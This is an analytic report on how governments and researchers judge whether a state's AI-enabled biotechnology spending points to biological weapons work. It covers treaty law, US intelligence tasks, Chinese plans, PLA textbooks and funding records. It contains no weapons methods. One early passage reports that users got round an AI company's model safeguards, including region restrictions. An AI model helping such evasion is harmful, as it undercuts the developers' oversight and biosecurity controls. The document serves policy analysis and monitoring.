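# Monitoring state investment in AI-enabled biotechnology for signs of weapons work

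## What analysts are looking for and who does the looking

Analysts who monitor state investment in AI-enabled biotechnology examine a government's plans, spending, research and facilities to judge whether its work on artificial intelligence and biology is moving toward weapons. AI-enabled biotechnology is biological research, design or production that relies on machine-learning models, which are programs that learn patterns from data. These analysts work in intelligence agencies, foreign ministries, legislatures, universities and think tanks. Most of their published work concerns China, though Russia, Iran and North Korea also come up regularly.

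Analysts' central difficulty is that biology is dual-use, meaning it has both peaceful and hostile uses. A laboratory needs dangerous microbes to test a vaccine against them. Army doctors study toxins because soldiers may be exposed to them. A model that predicts protein shapes works the same way for a drug company and a weapons designer, and a scientist can move between them without retraining. When a state spends more on this kind of work, an analyst can conclude that it is probably getting better at biology, but can't tell the purpose from the spending alone.

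Even a close view of researchers' work may not reveal their intent. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic reported that some people had got round the safeguards on its models, including those meant to keep out users from certain regions. Anthropic had a better view of their activity than most outside analysts ever get of a foreign laboratory. Yet it described these users as "working scientists" and did not assert that they intended harm, as the Congressional Research Service noted in *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026).

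### What the treaty bans

The law on biological weapons also depends on purpose. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) opened for signature in 1972, took effect in 1975 and had 189 members by December 2025, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2026). Under Article I, members promise never to develop, make, store or otherwise obtain biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for preventing disease, for protection or for other peaceful purposes. They also renounce weapons and delivery equipment designed to use such agents in war or for other hostile purposes. Article II requires them to destroy any such items they already hold or turn them to peaceful use. Both articles appear in the U.S. Department of State's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements*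 (2025), the yearly report in which American officials judge how countries comply with such treaties.

Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention restricts biological agents and toxins by type, quantity and purpose rather than listing forbidden microbes. An inspector who found a flask of anthrax bacteria would have to establish all three. A vaccine maker can justify a small stock but would have to explain a very large one. The article covers agents "whatever their origin or method of production", so it applies to a toxin designed with an AI model as it does to a natural one. It does not mention models, data or computing power. A state that trains a model on toxin data has not acquired a toxin by doing so, but the training could be a step in developing a weapon, so its purpose still matters.

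Members exchange some information through yearly declarations called confidence-building measures (CBMs), which they set up in 1987, expanded in 1991 and streamlined in 2011. States report on subjects such as their biological defence research and any past offensive programmes. The commitment is political, so a state that sends nothing breaks no law, and no inspector checks the declarations. The U.S. Department of State counted more than 100 submissions in 2023 and more than 110 in 2024, when the treaty had 186 members. About four in ten members therefore sent nothing in 2024, many of them presumably small states with little to declare. A declaration is most useful to an analyst when compared with another record. If a military institute publishes papers on toxins but its government's declarations never mention the work, the mismatch is worth pursuing, though it may be an oversight.

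The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) has no body to verify compliance. By contrast, the International Atomic Energy Agency applies safeguards to nuclear material, and the treaty on chemical weapons provides for routine on-site inspection of commercial plants above set thresholds. The BWC Meeting of States Parties' *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025) records that members agreed to meet in Geneva for three days each year from 2023 to 2026. In testimony to the Senate, *Arms Control and Transforming International Security Functions at the State Department* (2026), the US under secretary of state for arms control, Thomas DiNanno, said his officials were trying to make an AI verification system for the BWC a reality "in the very near term". Until such a system exists, each government has to judge the others' compliance for itself.

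### What counts as a weapons programme

American officials judge by a published definition. The U.S. Department of State describes a state biological weapons programme as an effort, approved by a country's leadership, to acquire, develop, modify, produce or retain biological agents for use or possible use as a weapon. Such a programme "would probably include one or more of the following":

- work on agents, or on devices to disperse them, from research through to testing
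- facilities that produce agents or dispersal devices, or that a state intends for producing them
- training, doctrine or plans for using agents
- use, or attempted use

The definition includes research, an earlier stage than development, where Article I of the treaty begins. But the department attached the phrase "as a weapon" to all four items, so a fermenter, a gene-sequencing centre or a cluster of computers does not fit any of them on its own. Leadership approval is even harder to observe from outside, because a government that had given it would have strong reason to keep the decision secret.

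It helps to separate capability, intent and activity. Capability is what a state could do with the people, equipment and knowledge it has. Intent is what its leaders want or have decided. Activity is what its institutions are actually doing. Budgets and building projects are mostly evidence of capability. Doctrine and orders are evidence of intent, and a production line for an agent with no peaceful use would be a clear case of activity. An analyst who writes that a rival "is building a bioweapons capability" may have seen only the capability and assumed the intent and activity.

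The department's entry on Iran shows why judgments about capability and intent should be assessed separately. Officials wrote that Iran could turn legitimate research to making lethal agents if its leaders demanded it, but that they did not know whether those leaders had issued a directive to keep the option open. They were more confident in judging that Iran had not given up its aim of researching agents for offensive purposes. A reader can accept the judgment about capability and still question the evidence for that aim.

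The department also grades its conclusions. It uses "violation" when it has determined that a state's conduct is contrary to a treaty obligation, and "compliance concern" when it has reason to believe that a state may have broken an obligation but the facts or the law remain uncertain. It makes no findings that relate solely to possible future breaches. Much state investment in AI and biology creates options for later without breaking any rule now, so the formal compliance process will tend to reach such work late, if at all. Earlier monitoring therefore depends on intelligence estimates and on researchers outside government.

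### The kinds of AI tool

AI-enabled biotechnology uses several kinds of AI, which do different things and leave different traces. General-purpose language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, answer questions, explain methods and write code. Biological design tools are trained on biological data and predict or design proteins, genomes or other biological parts. The best known is AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins. *Biological Intelligence in the AI Era*, from the German Marshall Fund (GMF), a think tank, cites Melissa Hopkins of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, who said at a GMF round table that language models may make biological knowledge easier to reach, while biological models may expand capability itself. The division is less strict in practice, because scientists also use language models to operate design tools.

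Automated laboratories carry out the physical work, using software and robots to run experiments with little or no human participation. A "cloud laboratory" lets a researcher order experiments remotely. These laboratories matter because an AI-generated design is only a prediction. The Congressional Research Service points out that someone must still synthesise and test the design before anyone knows whether it has any practical use. The White House also emphasised this step in its July 2026 policy on high-risk research, which does not apply to purely computational work unless it involves a country or other entity of concern.

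A state institute can use a foreign company's language model or download a published design tool with almost no change to its budget. The U.S. Department of State judged that China could probably use publicly available AI tools to advance weapons-related work, which would require no special Chinese investment in AI. Training a new design tool is more visible because it takes large datasets, computing power and specialists who often want to publish. An automated laboratory is also more visible because someone has to order and pay for its equipment. Analysts are therefore likely to learn more from investment records about laboratories and custom-built models than about the everyday use of publicly available tools.

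### Who does the monitoring

Intelligence agencies have the widest range of sources, including intercepted messages, informants and satellite images, and they publish the least of what they find. In the United States, their main public product is the *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community*. The law requires the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the American agencies, to produce it each year. The March 2026 edition discusses AI under technological challenges and covers weapons of mass destruction in a separate chapter, though AI-enabled weapons work belongs under both.

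Foreign ministries decide whether to turn such intelligence into formal accusations. The State Department writes its compliance report from evidence that the intelligence agencies supply. The Director of National Intelligence must concur, and the department consults the secretaries of defence and energy and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A published finding is therefore an agreed government position, which gives it more authority than one analyst's opinion but also exposes it to politics. Ministries also have their own governments to defend. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs describes China as a consistent supporter of banning and destroying all weapons of mass destruction. The U.S. Department of State found that every American activity in 2024 was consistent with the BWC. An analyst should ask what evidence for each statement an outsider could check.

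Legislatures monitor by ordering reports, questioning officials and setting up commissions. One such commission, the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, published an analysis of China in June 2026 that ChinaTechNews summarised in *China outpacing US in biotech race* (2026). The commission compared Chinese policy with its own recommendations on national strategy, regulation, infrastructure, investment and data. These areas suit a study of industrial strength, but success in all of them would be almost no evidence of whether China wants biological weapons, even though it would be strong evidence of China's capability.

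University centres and think tanks rely mainly on open-source analysis, which uses only material that anyone can lawfully obtain. Their advantage is that readers can check the work. *Deterrence by Resilience*, a long study by Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026) at Harvard's Belfer Center, includes parts on the risks of biological AI systems and on attribution, the task of establishing who caused a biological event. GMF uses the phrase "biological intelligence" for the ability to read biological, technological and policy signals before a crisis, a wider job that includes natural outbreaks. One speaker at its round table, Matthew McKnight of the company Perimeter Systems, wanted governments to treat it as a separate intelligence discipline, with steady funding and sensors around the world. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Trump-Xi Summit*, a post from September 2026, raises the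 possibility that perception may drive the risk of AI-assisted biological weapons more than capability does. If so, monitors affect the risk they study, because rival governments read what they publish.

### What Congress ordered in the 2026 intelligence law

The *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* gives U.S. agencies specific tasks on biotechnology. The tasks are in Division F, the Intelligence Authorization Act for the same year, and their deadlines run from 18 December 2025, when the act became law.

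| Section | Task | Due |
|---|---|---|
| 6611 | Six agencies each name a senior official to coordinate their biotechnology work | 18 March 2026 |
| 6612 | Plan for declassifying intelligence on biotechnology threats and sharing it with allies, companies and the rest of government | 18 March 2026, with a first progress report by 18 December 2026 |
| 6613 | Plan for securing enough cleared staff with biotechnology expertise | 18 March 2026 |
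| 6614 | Support for officials who review foreign purchases of companies that hold biological data | Briefing by 18 March 2026 |
| 6615 | Policy for buying products made with synthetic DNA or RNA from American production, and for avoiding Chinese suppliers that pose a threat | 18 March 2026 |
| 6616 | Strategy for closing gaps in intelligence on Chinese investment in US biotechnology and acquisition of its intellectual property | 18 March 2026 |
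| 6708 | National Intelligence Estimate on China's advances in biotechnology | 18 December 2026 |

Some of these tasks are narrower than their titles suggest. Section 6616 covers Chinese money and buyers in the American biotechnology sector, not what the Chinese government spends at home. Section 6613 calls for separate, exact counts of the people in each agency who work on biological weapons and those who work on other biotechnology threats. An analyst who studies whether civilian biotechnology is turning into weapons work could reasonably be counted in either group.

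A neighbouring provision, section 6706, may be as useful to investment analysts as any in the table. It orders the Director of National Intelligence to list the businesses, universities and other bodies in China that support the People's Liberation Army (PLA), the country's armed forces. The first list was due in mid-June 2026, with two more to follow at yearly intervals. Support includes scientific collaboration that materially helps military modernisation, a test broad enough that a biology department could meet it without doing any weapons work.

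The estimate under section 6708 is the most important of the products. The National Intelligence Council prepares National Intelligence Estimates, which are formal judgements on behalf of the intelligence agencies as a whole. Congress described this one in a single sentence, which requires it to cover China's advances in biotechnology and in any other field of science or technology that the director considers related. The sentence does not mention weapons, military use or intent, so the agencies could satisfy it with a study of capability alone. Congress did not ask for a public version either, although section 6716 of the same act requires an estimate on the Western Hemisphere with an unclassified summary published online.

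Delivery is hard to follow because none of the sections in the table requires the agencies to publish what they produce, so an estimate could reach the committees on time and leave no public trace. The public signs are indirect. In April 2026 Intelligence Online reported in *Comment le renseignement américain s'attaque au défi des biotechnologies* (2026) that the agencies had begun to reorganise to strengthen their coverage of biological and biotechnological threats. In August the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence published its report on the *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). Section 614 of that bill would require the director to identify which agencies would benefit from anonymised biological data and intelligence on foreign biological threats, and then send them that material. The committee had backed the bill by 14 votes to 3 in May, but it was not yet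 law in August. Senators wanted another order about sharing soon after section 6612, which suggests they thought the agencies still needed to improve.

### Cuts and mergers in the monitoring bodies

In the same act that set these tasks, Congress ordered the closure of the office best placed to coordinate them. The National Counterproliferation and Biosecurity Center, part of ODNI, was by law the intelligence agencies' lead on the spread of weapons of mass destruction and on foreign biological threats. Section 6404 required the director to close it within 180 days, by 16 June 2026. The center's duties remain in law. The director must appoint an official to oversee them, and references to the center in older laws now mean ODNI as a whole. Intelligence Online reported in April that the center was in its last weeks. In August a Washington Post story, published in The Philadelphia Inquirer as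 *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise*, reported that reorganisations had broken up the parts of ODNI and the Department of Homeland Security responsible for biological threats. The story does not name the center, but its account is consistent with a closure on schedule.

According to the same story, as many as 30 people at the White House worked on biological security by the end of President Biden's term, coordinating federal agencies and advising senior officials. The team shrank rapidly after President Trump returned to office, and three former officials said that at times nobody at the White House worked solely on biosecurity. Those who filled in included two CIA employees with little expertise in the field and a junior fellow without a security clearance, who could not have read a classified assessment of a foreign programme. The National Security Council's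 health security unit closed. The White House also emptied its pandemic preparedness office, then revived it when Ebola spread in Africa in the spring.

The State Department merged its arms control bureau, which had led the work on treaty compliance, with its nonproliferation bureau in a reorganisation that began in July 2025. DiNanno defended the merger by saying that the two bureaus had often been at odds. The merged bureau handles the BWC, while a new Bureau of Emerging Threats handles hostile uses of AI, so a case of AI-enabled weapons work would need both.

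It is uncertain how much all this has weakened monitoring. The account of the White House cuts comes from former officials who spoke anonymously. A White House official told the paper that the administration's commitment to addressing AI and biological risks was "clear and ongoing", but did not address the questions about staffing. Many of those who left had worked on coordinating policy or preparing for outbreaks, not on studying foreign laboratories. Their absence probably matters most among the officials who use intelligence, because they have to ask the agencies good questions and understand the answers. The direct measure would be the number of analysts working on the subject before and after. Section 6613 requires the agencies to count these analysts but does not require them to disclose the number.

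## Reading strategy documents and military writings

Analysts without access to secret intelligence usually start with what a state publishes. China publishes a lot, including national plans, ministry notices, military newspapers and textbooks for officers. These can look alike when quoted in English, and readers may mistake a retired general's opinion for a policy that the legislature approved.

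An analyst usually collects the text in its original language, establishes who issued it and with what authority, compares it with earlier editions, and looks for a budget, a deadline and a responsible body. The comparison matters because officials copy much of the text from one plan to the next, so a new sentence is more informative than a repeated one. The last step separates commitments from slogans, because someone will have to answer for a failure once officials have named a ministry, a sum and a date.

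At least three versions of the 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, are in circulation. NPC Observer's *15th Five Year Plan Draft* (2026) is a Chinese text marked as non-final. Hubei Daily (2026) printed the adopted text on 14 March, two days after the vote. EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)* is an English translation produced by an EU project on Chinese law. The two chapters on defence have the same headings in the draft and the translation, but the text under a heading can still change before a vote. An analyst should quote the adopted Chinese text, using the draft for comparison and the translation as a reading aid.

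### How much weight each document carries

| Document | Who issues it | What an analyst can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Five-year plan | The Communist Party's Central Committee proposes it and the legislature approves it | Priorities for the whole state |
| State Council plan | China's cabinet | Goals for one field, often with dates |
| Ministry action plan | One or more ministries | Projects, grants and responsible bodies |
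| Local plan | A province or city | Sites, buildings and subsidies |
| Military textbook | A PLA university or academy | What senior officers learn |
| Article by an officer | The author, with an editor's consent | One person's view |

The table lists documents from most to least authoritative, but those near the top are also the vaguest. An analyst looking for a particular laboratory will often learn more from a city's plan than from the national one, unless the city is just repeating national slogans to attract money.

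English translations make the Party's role in the five-year plan easy to miss. The Central Committee first issues a document on what the plan should contain. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology translated its title as *Proposal of the Central Committee of the Chinese Communist Party*, while the state news agency Xinhua called the same document "Recommendations". Both words make it sound optional, but the plan's opening sentence states that the plan was compiled in accordance with it. The finished plan then shapes the industrial, scientific, trade and investment policies below it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China’s 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026).

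Military documents have a separate hierarchy, with the "military strategic guidelines" that serve as China's military strategy at the top. The Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA, updates the guidelines periodically but has not published them in recent years, as Joel Wuthnow of the American National Defense University explained in China Brief's *What I Learned From the PLA’s Latest Strategy Textbook* (2021). This is partly why textbooks attract so much attention.

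### AI and biology in the plans

The 15th plan treats biology mainly as an industry. It lists biomedicine among the "strategic emerging industries" that China will develop first (China Daily, 2026). It lists biomanufacturing, which uses living cells to make materials and chemicals, among the "future industries". That second list also includes brain-computer interfaces and embodied AI, meaning AI that controls robots and other machines. The stated aim, in the Chinese text printed by Hubei Daily, is for these fields to become new sources of economic growth. The plan also promises legislation on biomedicine.

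The passage on future industries does poorly on the last step of the procedure. The drafters promise a way to increase investment and share risk, a group of national research institutes and some pilot zones. They give no sum, number of institutes or responsible ministry, and the only deadline is the end of the plan in 2030. An analyst can use the passage to see where money is likely to go, but has to find the amounts in funding records. The plan's list of major projects is a better source of concrete tasks. SESEC's *China Charts 15th Five-Year Plan, Prioritizing Tech, Green Growth, and Opening Up* counts 109 projects, 28 of which concern "new quality productive forces", the official phrase for growth based on advanced technology. These cover new industries, frontier technologies such as AI, and research infrastructure.

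The new plan puts more emphasis on combining digital technology with AI than the 14th plan, for 2021 to 2025, according to the state broadcaster CGTN (2026). The tone has also changed. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) reports a promise of "extraordinary measures" in AI, quantum technology and other fields, and quotes a researcher who remembered Chinese science officials talking five years earlier about catching up with the United States. The biological entries in the list of future industries are now closer to industrial and clinical use, with biomanufacturing and brain-computer interfaces where the 14th plan had gene technology and brain-inspired intelligence. These changes are good evidence that China wants to produce more with biology, but they are very little evidence of weapons work, because a government interested only in medicines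 and chemicals could have made the same changes.

Chinese planners have been pairing AI with biology for about a decade. Anna Puglisi's chapter in Rolland's *Under the Microscope* (National Bureau of Asian Research, 2024) traces the pairing to the science plan for 2016 to 2020, which listed "brain science and artificial intelligence" among key technologies in the life sciences, alongside synthetic biology and gene editing. A special plan of 2017 on military-civil fusion, China's policy of sharing technology, people and facilities between civilian and military bodies, named biotechnology and brain-inspired research as fields for that exchange. This is evidence that officials wanted the PLA to benefit from civilian biology, which would help military medicine as well as any weapons programme.

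An analyst who searches the new plan only for "military-civil fusion" could miss the phrase officials now often use instead, "integrated national strategies and strategic capabilities". Chapter 56 covers this subject, in the part on defence, well away from the passage on future industries. According to the defence publisher Janes, the plan gives priority to "intelligentised" warfare, which relies on AI and unmanned systems.

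The policy most relevant to AI-enabled biotechnology is "AI for Science". According to *Inside China’s “AI for Science” Strategy* (Goodrich, 2026), China's science ministry and its National Natural Science Foundation launched a joint initiative under that name in March 2023. Goodrich's examples come mostly from nuclear fusion and materials science. In materials, two ministries and the National Data Administration issued a plan in 2024 for a national data centre in Beijing, so outsiders can identify both the responsible bodies and the facility. Goodrich describes no equivalent for biology, though that may reflect his choice of examples. If a biology plan appears, signatures from only the health and science ministries would suggest ordinary research policy, while a military signatory would justify more questions.

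### A worked example: *Science of Military Strategy*

*Science of Military Strategy*, a textbook for senior PLA officers, is the Chinese text that appears most often in this debate. The Academy of Military Sciences published editions in 1987, 2001 and 2013. China's National Defense University published its own in 1999 and 2015, then revised the 2015 edition in 2017 and 2020. A team under the university's deputy commandant, Lieutenant General Xiao Tianliang, coordinated the 2020 revision, and one to three specialists wrote each chapter.

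In another chapter of *Under the Microscope*, Alexis Dale-Huang and Nathan Beauchamp-Mustafaga compared how the editions treat biology. The 2001 edition mentioned biological weapons only alongside nuclear and chemical ones, and the 2013 edition dealt mainly with preventing accidents and providing medical aid. The 2015 edition returned to brief mentions. The 2017 edition was the first with a whole section on biology as a military domain, and the 2020 revision kept it. Because the 2001 and 2013 editions came from a different institution, the fairest comparison is between the university's 2015, 2017 and 2020 editions. Across those three, the one large change came in 2017, before the Covid-19 pandemic. In his account of what was new in 2020, Wuthnow names biotechnology among the technologies behind "intelligentised" warfare, but he reports no change in the treatment of biology as a military domain.

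The 2020 edition calls biotechnology "one of the fastest-growing and cutting-edge new military fields". It describes possible future weapons, including some aimed at genes, the nervous system or particular populations. It urges China to take an active part in international biological conventions and gain more influence over the rules. It also calls for military biotechnology to draw on the biological resources of the whole society, through military-civil fusion, to seize the "commanding heights" of military conflict in this field.

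Elsa Kania and Wilson VornDick brought the section wide attention in Defense One's *Weaponizing Biotech* (2019). They quoted the 2017 edition's phrase about possible "specific ethnic genetic attacks" alongside work by several other military writers. One of these, Zhang Shibo, a retired general and former president of the National Defense University, also used the phrase in a 2017 book. Kania and VornDick concluded that the PLA was keenly interested in biology and that outsiders should keep watching, but not that China had such weapons. The two uses of the phrase should count for less than two independent sources would, because both came from people connected to the same institution in the same year.

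The CCP BioThreats Initiative, a think tank, went much further in January 2024. Its report, by Ryan Clarke, Xiaoxu Sean Lin and L.J. Eads, describes biological weapons as part of the Party's "standard order of battle" (the list of an army's units and equipment), according to The Washington Times (2024). The three also wrote that China had designed its research programmes for near-term use, for instance against Taiwan. Some of their evidence concerns experiments at particular institutes rather than military writings. On the writings, the newspaper's account relies on the same textbook phrase that Kania and VornDick had quoted and a 2015 article they had also cited, so the conclusion had become far stronger in five years without any stronger text to support it.

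Dale-Huang and Beauchamp-Mustafaga read the section more cautiously. They think it describes what military competition in biology could look like but does not indicate that China will use such weapons. They also judge that new biological weapons of this kind are unlikely to be used in combat in the near term.

To choose among these readings, an analyst has to decide whether the section expresses doctrine, takes part in a debate or reflects fear of what an enemy might do. The book's status is consistent with any of these. Wortzel (2022), writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, calls it the most authoritative explanation of Chinese military strategy available. Wuthnow prefers "doctrinal teaching materials" and says the books are not doctrine themselves, though their authors probably drew on secret documents, including the strategic guidelines. Either description fits a section that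 warns officers of a coming danger.

The authors' wording is more helpful. They can be direct when discussing the PLA's own practice, as in a new section on wartime political work, which begins with what the Party does in "carrying out our military's operations". The list of future biological weapons is not tied to any country and describes what the technology might do in anyone's hands. The sentences about China concern treaties, military-civil fusion and the commanding heights. The last two give the most support to concern about weapons work because they contain recommendations, but they recommend military biotechnology, a term that also covers vaccines and protective equipment.

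In the third part of the textbook, the table of contents lists chapters on building up the army, navy, air force, rocket force, space forces, cyber forces and even the reserves, but none on a biological force. This omission counts against using the textbook as evidence of a "standard order of battle", but it is weak evidence about China's actual forces because a state hiding a banned programme would be unlikely to give it a chapter.

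A 2016 article in *China Military Science*, which many specialists consider the PLA's leading journal, predicted that biotechnology would open up new combat methods and reduce the violence of war. Its co-author Guo Jiwei appears to be the military medical professor who wrote *War for Biological Dominance* in 2010, so a handful of enthusiasts may account for a good part of this literature. Researchers at the Academy of Military Sciences published work in 2020 on assessing and countering the risks of dual-use biotechnology. A military worried only about being attacked would publish work like the 2020 research, and one planning only to attack would have less reason to publish the 2016 article. The mixture looks most like a debate in which the textbook has told senior officers that biology will matter, and it does not establish that anyone has ordered a weapon.

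The most warlike phrase in the section, "commanding heights," is less distinctive than it sounds, because Chinese officials use such language for almost any technology they want to lead in. The phrase also appears in the stated aims of China's National Genebank, a civilian repository of genetic data that opened in 2016. The civilian science plan for 2016 to 2020 refers to seizing "a commanding position" in biotechnology.

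### The official position

China's official position includes the foreign ministry's declared support for banning biological weapons and remarks by the country's leader, Xi Jinping. In September 2021 he told a study session of the Politburo, the Party's senior leadership, to speed up biotechnology innovation and its industrial use, and to make China self-reliant in biosecurity technology. He has also listed biosecurity as a security challenge alongside climate change and cyber threats.

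A government would publish much the same statements whether or not it had a secret programme, so the statements can't show whether one exists. They do offer another explanation for the textbook's interest in treaties. In 2020, an author at China's National Defense University complained that developing countries, including China, had little influence over international biosafety rules and faced greater restraints as a result. Officers who share that grievance would want more say in the rules whatever their plans for weapons.

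### Sampling a larger body of writing

It is easy to read too much into a single passage, so some researchers look for patterns across many texts. In March 2026, RAND, an American research organisation, published one such study, *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*. Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 100 journal articles and news pieces from January 2024 to July 2025. They compiled their list of 16 journals by "snowballing", following each useful source to others. They also included everything that the faculty of one military college had published, and searched *PLA Daily* and state television by keyword.

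The team then grouped what it found by theme. Most of the research concerned "kill chains", the steps from finding a target to striking it, and the team divided this work into four topics, including passing data and getting several machines to cooperate. Logistics was another theme. The methods appendix explains how the team chose the journals but not how it assigned articles to themes, so another group could not easily check the sorting by repeating it.

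The choice of journals limits what the study can show about biology. The 16 journals cover weapons, computing, control systems, electronic warfare and missiles, and none covers biology or medicine. The researchers defend their sample partly on the ground that its content matches the PLA's stated goal of improving kill chains, but a sample drawn from journals such as *Tactical Missile Technology* would contain articles about striking targets in any case. To study AI and biology, a team would need to add journals such as *Military Medical Sciences* and search the engineering journals for biological terms. A search for AI alone would probably have missed a 2015 article in a naval engineering journal that called biotechnology the main engine of a new military revolution.

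Wang and colleagues also found little discussion of how AI might help spread weapons of mass destruction. They say they cannot tell whether PLA authors lack interest, leave the subject to civilian experts or write about it only in restricted journals, so the lack of discussion is neither reassuring nor a sign of concealment.

Military writings may also describe capabilities that no one has put into practice. The team found reports of PLA units using AI for logistics, but only concepts for faster combat decisions and cooperation between machines. If the same is true of biology, an article about a biological weapon may be several steps away from any laboratory work, and some of those steps may never happen.

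### Translation, quotation and access

Some Chinese terms cover more than one English idea. *Shengwu anquan* can mean biosafety, the prevention of accidents, or biosecurity, which includes protection against deliberate misuse. In Dale-Huang and Beauchamp-Mustafaga's footnotes, the same Chinese phrase appears once as "global biosafety governance" and once as "global biosecurity governance". Counts of "biosecurity" in translated texts therefore partly reflect translators' habits. The footnotes also include a 2013 article titled "Genetic Weapons—Pandora's Box that Can't Be Opened". *Buneng*, the word translated as "can't", can mean that something is impossible or that nobody should do it. The author almost certainly meant the title as a warning, but a hurried reader could take it as a technical judgement.

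Paraphrase can change a claim as much as translation does. In 2019, Kania and VornDick summarised a 2015 article by He Fuchu, then head of the PLA's medical academy, as arguing that biotechnology *will become* the new commanding heights of defence, in areas ranging from biomaterials to "brain control" weapons. In 2024, The Washington Times paraphrased him as saying that biotechnology *is* the commanding heights and *requires* such weapons, which turned a forecast with examples into a present need. Anyone relying on He's article should check the original Chinese.

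Some sources also contain simple dating errors, which do little harm unless someone uses them to build a timeline. The Congressional Research Service gives the new plan's dates as 2025 to 2030. Goodrich dates a computing cluster for "AI for Science" to April 2016, but he probably meant 2026, since by his own account a Chinese mathematician coined the term in 2018.

Selective quotation is harder to catch because every quoted word may be accurate. A writer can cite the textbook's line about attacks on particular populations and leave out the one about joining biological conventions, or do the reverse. The best protection is to read the whole section and report the sentences that don't fit the argument.

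Original Chinese texts are becoming harder to obtain. Many of the journals in the RAND study do not offer full texts online, so the team sometimes worked from abstracts or summaries. In 2023 CNKI, China's main academic database, suspended many foreign universities' access to dissertations and conference papers. Kania and VornDick had relied on one such dissertation, a 2016 study from the PLA's medical academy on enhancing soldiers' performance. English translations can also be slow to appear. The China Aerospace Studies Institute, a US Air Force centre, published its translation of the 2020 textbook in 2022, but its translation of the 2013 edition came out only in 2021. For eight years, readers without Chinese depended on the passages that others had chosen to translate. Analysts who find an original should save a dated copy at once, because the page may disappear before a colleague can check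 the quotation.

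## Tracing state funding and procurement

Analysts use records of individual payments to find the sums that China's national plans leave out. Most payments leave some trace because the people involved need something from outsiders. A fund manager wants other investors, a listed company must report its accounts to shareholders, and a military buyer has to describe a product before suppliers can bid to make it. The records have gaps because they weren't written for analysts looking for signs of weapons work.

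### The channels and their records

| Channel | How the money moves | Usual record | Usual gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research grants | A science agency pays an institute for a project | Project title, lead scientist, sometimes the sum, and credits in later papers | Who else will use the results |
| State laboratories | A ministry, academy or city pays for buildings, equipment and staff | Building approvals, equipment tenders, job advertisements | Work for outside clients |
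| Guidance funds | The state puts in some capital and seeks the rest from others | Announcements, company registrations, lists of investments | How much of the target arrived |
| Subsidies | A government gives grants, tax relief, cheap land or computing time | Local notices, listed companies' accounts | The value of help in kind |
| State-owned investors | A state company or fund buys shares | Share registers, prospectuses | Indirect holdings |
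| Military tenders and contracts | The armed forces invite bids and choose a supplier | Requests for proposals, award notices | Classified purchases |

Starting from the recipient is often easier than starting from the payer, because one company may receive state money through several channels. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, describe the drone maker Sichuan Tengden, which received large investments from two regional governments and sold a combat drone to the PLA Rocket Force. They still class it as a "nontraditional vendor", their term for a firm that does not report state ownership on its website. An analyst who relied on that label alone would miss the regional governments' investments.

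In-kind support is harder to value. The chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and a second US House committee wrote in the foreword to a joint report that leading Chinese AI developers were sustaining heavy losses with support from state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing. Biologists can use these companies' models, but the state support behind them would not appear in any biotechnology budget.

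### Why headline sums mislead

A government guidance fund combines state money with capital from companies, banks and other investors, then invests it in industries that officials have chosen. The most quoted figures come from the US National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB). Its *U.S. vs. China*, which compares Chinese policy with the commission's own recommendations, reports that the number of announced funds peaked in 2021 at around 1,800, with capital goals of more than $1.5 trillion. The average goal was therefore over $800 million per fund.

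Although it appears in a paper about biotechnology, the $1.5 trillion is a goal for funds across all the favoured industries. NSCEB does not say how much the funds raised, and notes that many fail because of risk-averse partners and illicit use of the money. The figure is therefore evidence of official ambition in 2021 and should not be used to estimate spending. Some funds do produce results. NSCEB credits a sub-fund of a 2015 national venture fund with helping to launch Lepu Biopharma, which later listed in Hong Kong and released a new antibody-based drug in 2025.

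To compare a fund's goal with its actual spending, an analyst needs to know how much its partners have promised, how much they have paid in and how much the managers have invested. Chinese business registrations help establish the first amount because firms must report the total that shareholders have committed, though shareholders may pay years later or not at all. Checking the fund's list of investments against the recipient companies' accounts gives a better estimate of its spending.

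Government funding may produce little at first, even after it has been formally appropriated. The US Congress appropriated $400 million over fiscal years 2023 and 2024 for a network of biomanufacturing plants under a programme called BioMADE. When NSCEB made its comparison, BioMADE had announced three plants, but none was operating.

Central and local figures also overlap. Suppose a national fund of 10 billion yuan puts 2 billion into a provincial fund of 5 billion, which puts 1 billion into a city fund of 2 billion. The three announcements add up to 17 billion yuan, but the funds hold only 14 billion between them. Totals for a city or province may also include investment by foreign companies. AstraZeneca, for example, pledged in January 2026 to invest $15 billion in China, and a careless analyst could count its new plants as state investment.

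In most budgets, "biotechnology" means medicine, farming and industrial chemistry. In 2023, for example, China offered domestic companies incentives to make products from a list of 32 molecules, which according to NSCEB include ingredients for drugs, packaging, food preservatives and solvents. Budgets rarely list AI-enabled work separately, so analysts usually have to estimate its share.

### An illustrative estimate

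Suppose a fund announces 10 billion yuan over ten years and raises 60% of it, or 6 billion. If its managers put 30% of that money into biotechnology (1.8 billion), and 20% of the biotechnology money goes to AI-enabled work, that work receives 360 million yuan, or 3.6% of the announced amount. Spread evenly over the ten years, that is 36 million a year.

The percentages are invented, and real ones would be uncertain. The table shows how the yearly figure changes when one share changes and the others stay the same.

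| Share | Starting value | Range tried | AI-enabled biotechnology, yuan a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raised | 60% | 30% to 90% | 18 million to 54 million |
| Spent on biotechnology | 30% | 10% to 50% | 12 million to 60 million |
| AI-enabled | 20% | 5% to 40% | 9 million to 72 million |
| All three together | | Lowest to highest | 1.5 million to 180 million |

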